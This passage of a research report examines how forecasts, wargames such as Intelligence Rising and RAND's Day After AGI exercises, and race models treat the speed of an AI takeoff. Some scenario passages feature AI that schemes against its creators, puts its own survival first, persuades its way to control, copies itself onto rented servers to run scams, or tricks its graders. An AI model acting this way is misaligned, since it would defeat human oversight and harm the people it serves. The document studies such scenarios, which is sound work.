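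Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise these forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took the study to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

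They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI leads gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations from their model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. Half of these reach a superhuman researcher by February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May makes the dates later, because it implies slower growth in AI's contribution.

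The agreement is less reassuring than it seems because most of these methods rely on data from one company. The filtered simulations are also the model's most extreme ones. The model failed to predict the present, which is a reason to doubt its predictions for the next year. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

How surprising the result is depends on where in METR's range the truth lies. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low end would match his forecast. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)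 thought METR's report was "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Zvi finds the report believable, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 is unusually easy to check because it makes many dated predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside review, found that essentially all the events the scenario placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Reality had therefore covered about five months of the story in six months. The reviewer noted that these were the easiest predictions to check. The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the superhuman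 coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028. By August 2026, the team had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

An overall pace can hide slow progress on the measure that matters most for takeoff, which is how much AI speeds up research. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted by then. The forecasting team replied that revenue, which had been at 80% of its predicted level, had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is relevant to how useful customers find AI, but the reply doesn't answer the objection about research.

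METR's study has now reversed the earlier grade on that measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold effect puts AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. A change this large in under a year could mean that AI's contribution grew very quickly in 2026, or that the earlier or later estimate was poor. These grades cover the period before takeoff. The takeoff forecast begins with a superhuman coder, and its first testable claim is that the multiplier will then rise from 5 to 25 in about five months.

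## How does the game Intelligence Rising make progress compound?

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams playing governments and AI companies play through a decade or more of AI development in an afternoon. Players can change the pace of research, and the designer has to write rules for how much, whereas in AI 2027's takeoff forecast the pace follows from the forecasters' inputs. A team that makes a breakthrough can gain researchers, who then help it make the next one.

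### From free play to fixed rules

The game grew out of a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took part, and CSER's *Intelligence Rising* says the role-play "did not end well". He and his colleagues spent the next two years running free-form games in which players chose their own roles and could try anything. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events, with three to 70 participants each.

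Each turn in these early games represented one or two years, and the facilitator decided how far technology had advanced by the end of it. One game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, plans for a Chinese city on Mars, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that insiders thought had a 25% to 75% chance of being safe.

The designers wrote the first fixed rules at a five-day workshop in 2019 and began testing an online version in April 2020. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has looked after the game since 2022. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* lists a newer simulation from the charity, Science 2030, about the next five years of AI in science.

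### One turn

The standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two technology companies, usually Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent. Each team has scores for military "hard" power, soft power, cyber power and budget, and a stock of AI "talent" for research. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that teaches players the rules, allows about half an hour for a turn, which represents two years. A turn goes roughly like this:

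1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public. Players can invent these freely, so an action might be a new law, a cyberattack or a hiring campaign.
3. Each team assigns all of its talent to research projects, in public or in secret.
4. The facilitator resolves all the teams' choices together. Dice decide the uncertain ones, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success, and a research project gets one die for each unit of talent.
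5. The facilitator describes what has happened to the world, and the teams receive whatever their new technologies bring.

Because a team must assign all its researchers in the third step, it can't slow AI down by leaving them idle. It can only move them to safety research or to products.

The research projects sit on a technology tree. The 2020 version had many branches. Avin and colleagues noticed that players with too many options picked one at random, settled for something good enough, or headed straight for a distant technology. The designers later cut the tree to two lanes with four levels each. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments.

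The fourth level makes possible what the game calls radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI that pursues its own goals or a broad collection of AI services. A team that builds either one rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. The team wins if it is safe, and everyone loses if it isn't. A team can also win by keeping one of its four scores at least three points above everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone also loses if a shared score for global stability falls to zero.

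Since the game normally ends when someone deploys this AI, it mostly covers the years before takeoff. The facilitator's closing story covers whatever happens between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Two-year turns would also be too long to play through a fast takeoff. AI 2027 forecasts ten months from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, which is less than half of one turn.

### Where a gain feeds back

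Progress compounds through the rewards on the technology cards. The slides show three of these cards, all from the first level of the language lane. A research paper called "General Language Model" gives the team an extra unit of talent, a text-completion product adds a point to its budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power.

The first card helps research directly, because the extra unit of talent gives the team another die on every later turn. The other two can help indirectly, since a team can spend budget on hiring or use soft power to attract researchers. But this uses one of the team's two policy actions, which it may need to defend itself or negotiate a treaty. The number of actions also stays fixed as talent grows, so a government has no more actions to use against a company with twelve units of talent than against one with four.

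It is less clear what the extra talent represents. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the designers were first thinking of DeepMind in 2019, where good researchers produced breakthroughs that attracted other good researchers. This feedback loop doesn't require AI to do any research, and it may not speed up the whole field. If Alphabet hires a unit of talent away from Tencent, Alphabet gains a die, Tencent loses one, and the world has as many researchers as before, whereas AI that does research adds to the total. A designer who wants to study takeoff would have to model the two effects separately, since hiring mostly determines who is ahead and research done by AI determines how fast everyone progresses.

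Talent in the game came to include data and compute as well as people. A team short of chips can therefore compensate by hiring, which treats people and compute as perfect substitutes, an assumption questioned in an earlier section. The designers later added a separate mechanism for compute after a participant asked for one.

### What the price list decides

How strongly progress compounds depends on how many research points an advance requires and how many it adds to later turns. Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than the game's own, that a team starts with 4 research points a turn, and that an advance requires 4 points and adds 1 point to every later turn. If the requirement stays at 4 points and the team can complete fractions of an advance, its capacity grows by 25% a turn. If the requirement instead rises in step with capacity, the team can complete exactly one advance each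 turn, and its capacity grows by one point a turn.

| After turn | Price fixed at 4, fractions allowed | Price fixed at 4, whole advances only, leftovers lost | Price equal to current capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 15.3 | 12 | 10 |

The requirements for each advance therefore play the same role as diminishing returns in an equation. In the Jones equation, a fixed requirement corresponds to r = 1 and a rising one to about r = ½. Even a fixed requirement gives only steady growth, because each advance adds one point however large the team already is. For progress to accelerate, advances would have to require less or bring bigger rewards, as in this report's first example of a technology tree, where each level doubled a team's capacity.

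The middle column shows how a small rule can hide compounding. If teams can buy only whole advances and lose any leftover points, four turns at a fixed price look exactly like four turns at a rising one. The slides allow for four to six turns, so a session could end before the difference appeared. Adding turns is hard because games are already long. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that a full game takes four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher told the reporter that attempts to shorten it hadn't worked.

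The speed of compounding also depends on turn length. At 25% growth per two-year turn, capacity takes more than six years to double. With three-month turns, the same cards would double it in about nine months.

Dice weaken the compounding further. Suppose a project needs one success and each die succeeds on a 5 or 6. Four units of talent then have an 80% chance of completing it and eight have a 96% chance, so doubling the team adds little. Spreading four units over four projects would produce 1.3 advances on average, compared with 0.8 if all four worked on one project. But a tree with two lanes has few basic research projects to spread them over.

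Turns also set a minimum time for each round of feedback, like the one Ord described. If a team must finish each level before starting the next, and finds out only at the end of a turn whether it has succeeded, it needs at least four turns, or eight years, to reach the top of a four-level lane, however much talent it has.

### Alphabet's gamble

One early online game, with five players and Gruetzemacher as facilitator, illustrates these rules. Alphabet assigned its researchers to new technologies and spent part of its budget on attracting more researchers. It then had to give up a round of that research to develop products and earn the money back.

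Meanwhile, the American team spent six in-game years negotiating an agreement under which all four teams would stop most research on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. They expected this to stop the race, but companies that no player controlled kept advancing in the facilitator's narration. The rules determined the players' own progress, while the facilitator decided how the rest of the world progressed, which the agreement could not limit.

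China had been quietly building up cyber power and was close to winning that way. The American team let Alphabet research cyber weapons in breach of the agreement. Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, which unlocked the AGI card. It did this in public, partly because the player wasn't sure how secret moves worked. By the time the American team realised what was happening, it had used both of its actions for the turn.

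China responded with cyberattacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters. Within a turn, the attacks wiped out the lead in talent that Alphabet had built up over the whole game and left it with a single unit. The company rolled its one die for AGI and failed. Under the rule in the slides, one die succeeds a third of the time, compared with 80% for four. The United States then used nuclear weapons, but China kept its lead in cyber power, spent years checking the safety of its own AI, and deployed it successfully after one last roll.

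The growth models allow research capacity to slow down, but they don't include the possibility that someone bombs it. A game can include the possibility that compounding progress makes the leader a target, which would affect both how long a takeoff lasts and who wins. One game can't show how likely that is. The player who ran China had played before and had set out to exploit opponents he expected to cooperate.

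### What the facilitators took from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns across 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. They relied on the memories of the three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who hadn't run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of the notes from their own games, but notes existed for only 17 of the 43. Each facilitator then independently listed answers to three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines, and how running the game had changed their views. In a final session, the three sorted their answers into groups.

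Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the same last turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and a single failure spoils the ending for everyone. If three teams each had an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed only 51% of the time. These ties happen partly because other companies can also start on the final step once one team publishes a breakthrough or the facilitator introduces it as an independent discovery. The two-year turns probably contribute too, because a company that finishes 20 months after its rival can land on the same turn. With three-month turns, it would be six or seven turns behind, which could be a decisive gap in a fast takeoff.

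Companies also tend to outpace governments. Government teams mostly react to problems that earlier AI has caused, and some are still working on misinformation while companies are close to transformative AI. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and usually falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. But the facilitators say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players' choices determined whether governments acted early, and governments usually did not, even though at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to.

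Races also affect how teams use their research capacity. Companies tend to put most of it into reaching the next level and turn to safety research only when the end is near. A team that falls behind often attacks the leader, as China did in Alphabet's game. Cutting off the supply of chips slows AI progress but doesn't stop it. The facilitators also report that no team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although they offered nearly every deploying team that choice. This seems to conflict with the game just described, which was probably one of the 43 and in which China spent years on safety checks before deploying. The facilitators may have meant something narrower, or they may have forgotten a case, since they have no notes from most of the games.

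### A pace chosen to surprise

The designers made progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly because they wanted players to leave thinking that AI might arrive sooner than they had assumed. They also had a practical reason, since nobody can convincingly play the president of the United States in 2100. Avin and colleagues listed the speed as a limitation in 2020 and said that they pointed it out to players after every game.

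By 2024, the facilitators thought the accelerated pace was "surprisingly more accurate" than they had intended. They still often found it hard to accept what continued progress at that rate would mean, and sometimes hard to reconcile the game with their daily lives. They were emotionally unprepared for ChatGPT's release, although the game had already included a boom in AI products. A player who attends one session will probably struggle with the pace more than facilitators who have watched dozens of simulated AI races.

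The match with reality is weaker evidence for the game's rules than it sounds. The facilitators judged the match themselves and give no measurements. It also covers only the lower part of the tree, since nobody had built anything like the fourth level by 2024. A game with a fixed list of dates could have matched those years equally well, so the comparison can't show whether "+1 Talent" is a good model of how AI speeds up research.

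Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The same three people designed the game, ran it, studied it and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic background, and they regularly exchanged experiences, so their impressions aren't independent. Each ran the game a little differently, for example in how they decided whether advanced AI was safe. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and word of mouth brought in groups that were already interested in AI risk. The game follows a few giant companies, although start-ups have produced much of the most innovative AI. The facilitators would like other teams to develop and run their own role-plays about AI so people can compare the lessons.

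## How do exercises that begin near the takeoff treat its speed?

A game of Intelligence Rising usually ends about where a takeoff would begin. Some designers skip the years of build-up and start there. Before anyone plays, they have to decide how capable AI already is, who has it and, in most cases, how fast it will improve. The AI Futures Project takes these settings from its own scenario, *AI 2027*. RAND leaves out most of the takeoff and has players deal with a single crisis.

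### Starting from a superhuman coder

AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players. The group has run it more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is running a copy. Research on both sides is speeding up.

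The designers start there because it is the last point in their scenario that they feel they can predict at all robustly. They think major government intervention is unlikely before someone automates research engineering, and that no AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures. These are sensible reasons for skipping the earlier years, but starting the game with these assumptions also makes the race close from the first turn. In a game that started two years earlier, an American team might have spent the time on security and reached the superhuman coder with a lead.

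In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recounts a game with about a dozen players. Two played the American president and his chief of staff, one represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. The AI's abilities followed the pace of *AI 2027*, with superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable over the rounds, including at training its own successors.

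Progress in this exercise is therefore fixed, at least at first. In the story, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI, but the forecast sets that acceleration. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, it doesn't depend on how players divide their researchers.

Rounds that cover equal spans of simulated time fit an accelerating takeoff badly. Suppose every round covers three months and progress follows the group's takeoff forecast, in which getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes 118 years' worth of human research. The first round contains about 1.7 years' worth, the second about 5 and the third about 32, and superintelligence arrives in the sixth week of the fourth round. Players have half an hour for each round, although the third contains about 19 times as much progress as the first.

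Rounds with equal amounts of progress would cause a different problem. A four-hour exercise has room for at most eight half-hour rounds. If each covered an eighth of the 118 years of progress, the first would span nearly eight months of calendar time and the last about three days. A government would get one move in the first three-quarters of the takeoff and seven in the rest.

The schedule also leaves people to guess what each announced level of capability would allow an AI to do. Adler, who played the AI, admits that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be, so the AI in the game may fall further behind its announced abilities with every round. People can also overestimate what an AI could do. AI characters in these games have taken control through persuasion before they were superhuman at it, because everyone important was taking advice from AI, and at least one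 player doubts that real systems would be so persuasive.

A dice roll at the start sets the AI's values. Adler rolled a character that wasn't evil but would put its own survival above doing right by humanity. In Intelligence Rising, a team rolls for safety only when it deploys its final system. An early roll gives the other players time to discover a bad result, and how much time depends on the pace of the takeoff. But because the roll comes before anyone has acted, players can't improve the odds by being careful, and can only find and correct the problem afterwards.

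### What players can still change

The schedule describes how AI progresses if nobody stops it. In one variant of the exercise, the American government is far more worried about AI than the designers expect it to be, and leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. When one group played this variant, the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in another variant, called "Optimal China", in which the Chinese government has those worries and everyone else behaves as usual.

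A player who took part in both games thought the difference came from bargaining power. In the first, China would lose the race without a deal, so it would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, the United States had more computing power and more influence, and China had nothing to offer a leader determined to continue. Play also began only about nine months before superintelligence, or three rounds if each covers three months. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. Two games can't settle who is right, but they show that an agreement between players can override the forecast.

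Players can also change how much compute there is. In the "Optimal China" game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, and Taiwan became more important because its factories were the largest source of new chips. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a month's production adds roughly a tenth to it. If strikes destroyed four-fifths of the stock, the same month's production would equal about half of what was left. In a nine-month takeoff, new chips would normally matter much less than existing ones, but an attack could reverse that within a turn.

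The facilitator then has to decide how much the loss slows research. The Jones equation gives a rough answer. AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments, so losing four-fifths of the chips cuts both to a fifth, and research effort falls to a fifth too, however easily labour can replace compute. Progress that would have taken three months now takes 15 if working in parallel loses no efficiency (λ = 1), or a little under seven if λ is ½. A facilitator with a few minutes to prepare the next round could defend either figure, and the choice might decide the game. One player wished the exercise could respond reliably to creative strategies instead of depending on the facilitator's quick rulings.

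The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with superintelligence. The schedule produces this outcome unless players prevent it, so it is not evidence that superintelligence would really arrive so soon. The events along the way are less predictable. Every run has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. In some runs, governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power.

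Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and that scenario now sets the pace of the exercise. A game that plays out like the scenario is therefore only weak evidence for either one.

A retreat simulation by Contrary Research sets its pace in a similar way. In its background timeline, an intelligence explosion begins in late 2027, with AI making a year's progress every week. That is a progress multiplier of about 52, which the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast also reaches that autumn. In the simulation's timeline, the most advanced system turns out to be scheming against its creators. Players work towards goals such as keeping America's lead in AI, and their decisions over 18 months are supposed to determine whether there is cooperation, an arms race or catastrophe in 2028.

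### One crisis and two turns

RAND's Day After AGI exercises have no schedule of AI progress that players could change. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. The designers expect governments to make AI policy largely by reacting to crises, so they want to learn what officials would wish they had prepared.

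*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise format for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. They usually play the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while the facilitator plays the national security adviser. After an expert briefs them, they discuss options their imaginary staffs have drawn up and agree on advice for the president. A second briefing then changes the situation, usually for the worse, and they advise again.

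In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots and infrastructure, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to seize factories.

The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to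 setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons.

These results come from four runs with 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, 11 of them in a single group. The other three groups consisted mostly of analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the findings are better evidence of what informed people would worry about than of what a real cabinet would do.

The designers set these scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology and world politics are otherwise much as they are today. This keeps the briefing short, but it also implies a takeoff in which AI goes from its present abilities to taking over factories while cyber defences stay the same. If Christiano is right that slightly worse systems come first, weaker rogue agents would already have caused smaller incidents, and companies and governments would have responded to them. Robot Insurgency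 fits better with a sudden jump, or with progress that one company has kept secret.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise that concerns the speed of AI more directly. Players first hear that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks for the government's support.

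The designers supply these claims but leave players to judge whether they are true and what would follow. Players argued over what was holding AI companies back, and often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. Some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players' advice to the president depended on how much time they thought was left to act. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

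In most games, the designer knows the takeoff speed and the players discover it. In this exercise the players disagree about it, so an observer can see how beliefs about speed affect advice. But the people who expected a lasting advantage may have differed from the others in many ways. A fairer test would tell some groups in an intelligence report that the American company's lead will be decisive within three months, tell others that rivals will catch up within a year, and compare their recommendations.

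Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) continued the series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, running ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The virus causes a pandemic while several countries and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need, but disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. The speed of AI research matters little in this crisis because the harm comes from a capability that already exists.

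Leaving out the feedback loop makes the exercises easy to repeat. Nobody has to track research points or decide how much a lost data centre matters. Former deputy secretaries can spare two hours more easily than a day, and RAND can compare the groups' discussions because every group faces almost the same crisis.

The drawback is that the players' advice has no consequences. The second briefing contains the same news whatever they recommended in the first turn, so a group can't discover that it waited too long or that its response made the race worse. Players also can't weigh a slower but safer AI programme against a faster one, because no programme advances during the game. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players have some of the tools that earlier groups asked for, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. Those runs would test whether the tools help in a crisis, but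 not whether anyone could build them in time. Writing two versions of the second briefing, one for groups that acted early and one for groups that waited, would give the players' advice some consequences.

A week without AI progress is more realistic if the crisis happens early in the takeoff. *AI 2027*'s forecast gives a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, so a week contains five weeks' worth of human-only research, which players can reasonably ignore. The forecast gives a multiplier of 250 for a superintelligent researcher, so the same week contains almost five years' worth, and the AI in the second briefing should be far more capable than the AI in the first.

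### Speed as a yes-or-no question

Written scenarios have no players, so the writers have to choose the pace themselves. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, narrowed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI down to nine. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors or whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement. There are 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers threw out those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity.

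In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five dated stories with two endings each. They arrange the stories on a chart by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, though they say neither axis is precisely defined. The stories range from a plateau in progress to a rapid takeoff caused by self-improving AI.

Among the nine questions, the one closest to takeoff speed is whether AI agents could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast, even if nobody uses them for it. A threefold speed-up and a 250-fold one both count as "yes", so the answer can't distinguish a gradual takeoff from one lasting a few months. The researchers considered a separate question about what they call a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from automating half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. They left it out of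 the nine because they thought such a takeoff would mainly make misaligned AI more likely.

That seems too narrow. A one-year lead matters much more in a one-month takeoff than in a ten-year one, and 20 governments could hardly negotiate a treaty in a month. A very fast takeoff would therefore change the importance of other questions on the list. The name is also confusing, because a smooth takeoff could still last less than a month.

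The method also assumes a link between speed and rivalry. The researchers rejected futures in which the United States and China race to develop AI without the threefold speed-up, because they doubted that governments would otherwise make AI a national security priority. None of the stories combines slow progress with an arms race because the researchers ruled that combination out in advance. RAND's Two Moonshots gives a plausible reason to keep it, since a government might spend $200 billion because it expects fast progress, whether or not that progress comes.

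Each story opens with its assumptions about progress. In The Plateau, developers run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In 2027, the leading company tries one last training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and people have time to adapt to the tools they already have. In the other, the run works, a rival matches it four months later and releases the model's weights, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of hacking. The endings diverge on the uncertain result of one training run, which a smooth growth curve would not capture. The story's timing already looks doubtful, because it has progress levelling off by late 2026, when METR found Anthropic's models improving almost twice as fast as before.

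The third story shows how much politics can slow a takeoff. In late 2027, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before its developer and the American authorities shut it down. The scare leads to international talks, and the United States and China later restrict the release of more capable models. By 2029 in the more hopeful ending, AI has reached superhuman coding, the milestone at which the AI Futures Project's exercise begins. A treaty then limits how capable licensed companies' systems may be, and member countries vote each year on whether to raise the limit. By late 2032, world output is growing by 7% a year, a rate that would double it in about ten years, whereas Christiano's slow takeoff requires a doubling in four.

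In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within nine months. The difference in speed between the two groups' stories comes partly from the treaty and partly from their technical assumptions, and readers can't separate these causes from the stories alone. A game could separate them better by starting both groups' worlds from the same AI and letting players decide whether to sign the treaty.

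### The designs side by side

The length of a turn can determine whether players see an event unfold. China's 12-month programme in Two Moonshots would take up half a turn in Intelligence Rising but about four rounds in the AI Futures Project's exercise.

| Design | What sets the pace of AI | Can players alter it? | Calendar time in one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Research talent, dice and a technology tree, with the facilitator deciding for companies nobody plays | Yes, through the rules | Two years |
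| AI Futures Project's exercise | The forecast in *AI 2027* | Yes, if they agree a pause or destroy compute, with the facilitator judging the effect | A few months |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | The two briefings | No | About a week between the two turns |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | Claims in the briefings, which players have to assess | No, though they can recommend ways to speed AI up or slow it down | Two turns, with China's programme due to last 12 months |
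| Centre for Future Generations' scenarios | The authors' assumptions for each story | There are no players | No turns, but each passage covers between a few months and about two years |

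## How does the assumed speed shape the outcome, and what do the results prove?

Players in RAND's Two Moonshots disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The answer depends largely on how fast AI is improving at the time, so the same head start can be a minor commercial edge in one simulation and decisive in another. With a progress multiplier of 1.5, a company's six-month lead over its rival equals nine months of progress by people working without AI. With a multiplier of 10, it equals five years. The five years up to late 2026 include the entire history of ChatGPT.

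With the same chips and skill, the rival reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, however fast both are improving, but the gap in capability at any given moment depends on r. Suppose AI does all the research at two laboratories, working in parallel loses nothing, and the only difference between them is that one has software twice as efficient. After the leader's software efficiency doubles five more times, it is 11 times the follower's if r is 2, still twice the follower's if r is 1, and only 1.15 times the follower's if r is 0.7. Rules that make progress fade therefore also let laggards narrow the capability gap, even if nobody copies or steals anything.

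A lead in capability matters more when there is less uncertainty about the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the front-runner's chance of winning, if neither side races, as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The front-runner wins 73% of the time if its lead equals σ, and 99% of the time if its lead is five times σ.

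### Theft, response times and agreements

A faster takeoff makes stealing a model more rewarding, but the stolen copy also goes out of date sooner. At a multiplier of 10, a thief six months behind the leader gains five years of ordinary progress at once. If the thief can't improve the copy, it is two and a half years of ordinary progress behind again three months later. A thief with plenty of chips can use the stolen model for research and stay close to the leader.

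Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. Late in a game, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could undo years of the victim's work. Theft on the last turn is especially powerful because the victim has no turns left to regain its lead. If each turn covered less time, the victim might have several turns to recover.

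Speed also limits how long an agreement to stop can hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it gets most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have 12 months to discover secret research and respond, so a government that takes three months to act would have nine months to discover it. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, leaving the same government about six weeks.

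Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so each month a country that cheats could cover the same distance faster. In Gan's example, the time needed to catch up falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and the inspections needed to deter cheating then cost more than a country gains from the agreement. By the end of the second year, catching up takes 5.74 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from holding even at the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, so even with the cheaper inspections, an agreement like the one in the example would fail about halfway through. The dates depend on invented national payoffs, but a facilitator could easily add the mechanism to a game by giving players less warning of a breach on each turn of a pause.

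### Race models without compounding

In formal race models, each side chooses its best response to the others. In an early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to that team's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

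If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the same level of safety:

safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2, abandoning all precautions is worth half the full range of capability. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
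|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information raises the risk in this game because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. But each team chooses only once and nothing grows over time, so takeoff speed enters only through the assumption that whoever finishes first wins everything. That assumption fits a very fast takeoff much better than a slow one.

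*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is pacing, in which the leader goes a limited distance beyond what is safe and then waits. At intermediate levels, the same danger can lead to either racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

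In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two papers reach different conclusions about information largely because Armstrong and colleagues give teams no chance to respond to what they learn. Real races allow responses, so Fudenberg and Koh's later result is probably the better guide. Compounding progress would strengthen the effect of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh cap each firm's speed, so a three-month delay can hide at most three months of work at full speed. If AI made progress 10 times faster, the same delay would hide two and a half years of ordinary progress.

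### A race in which progress compounds

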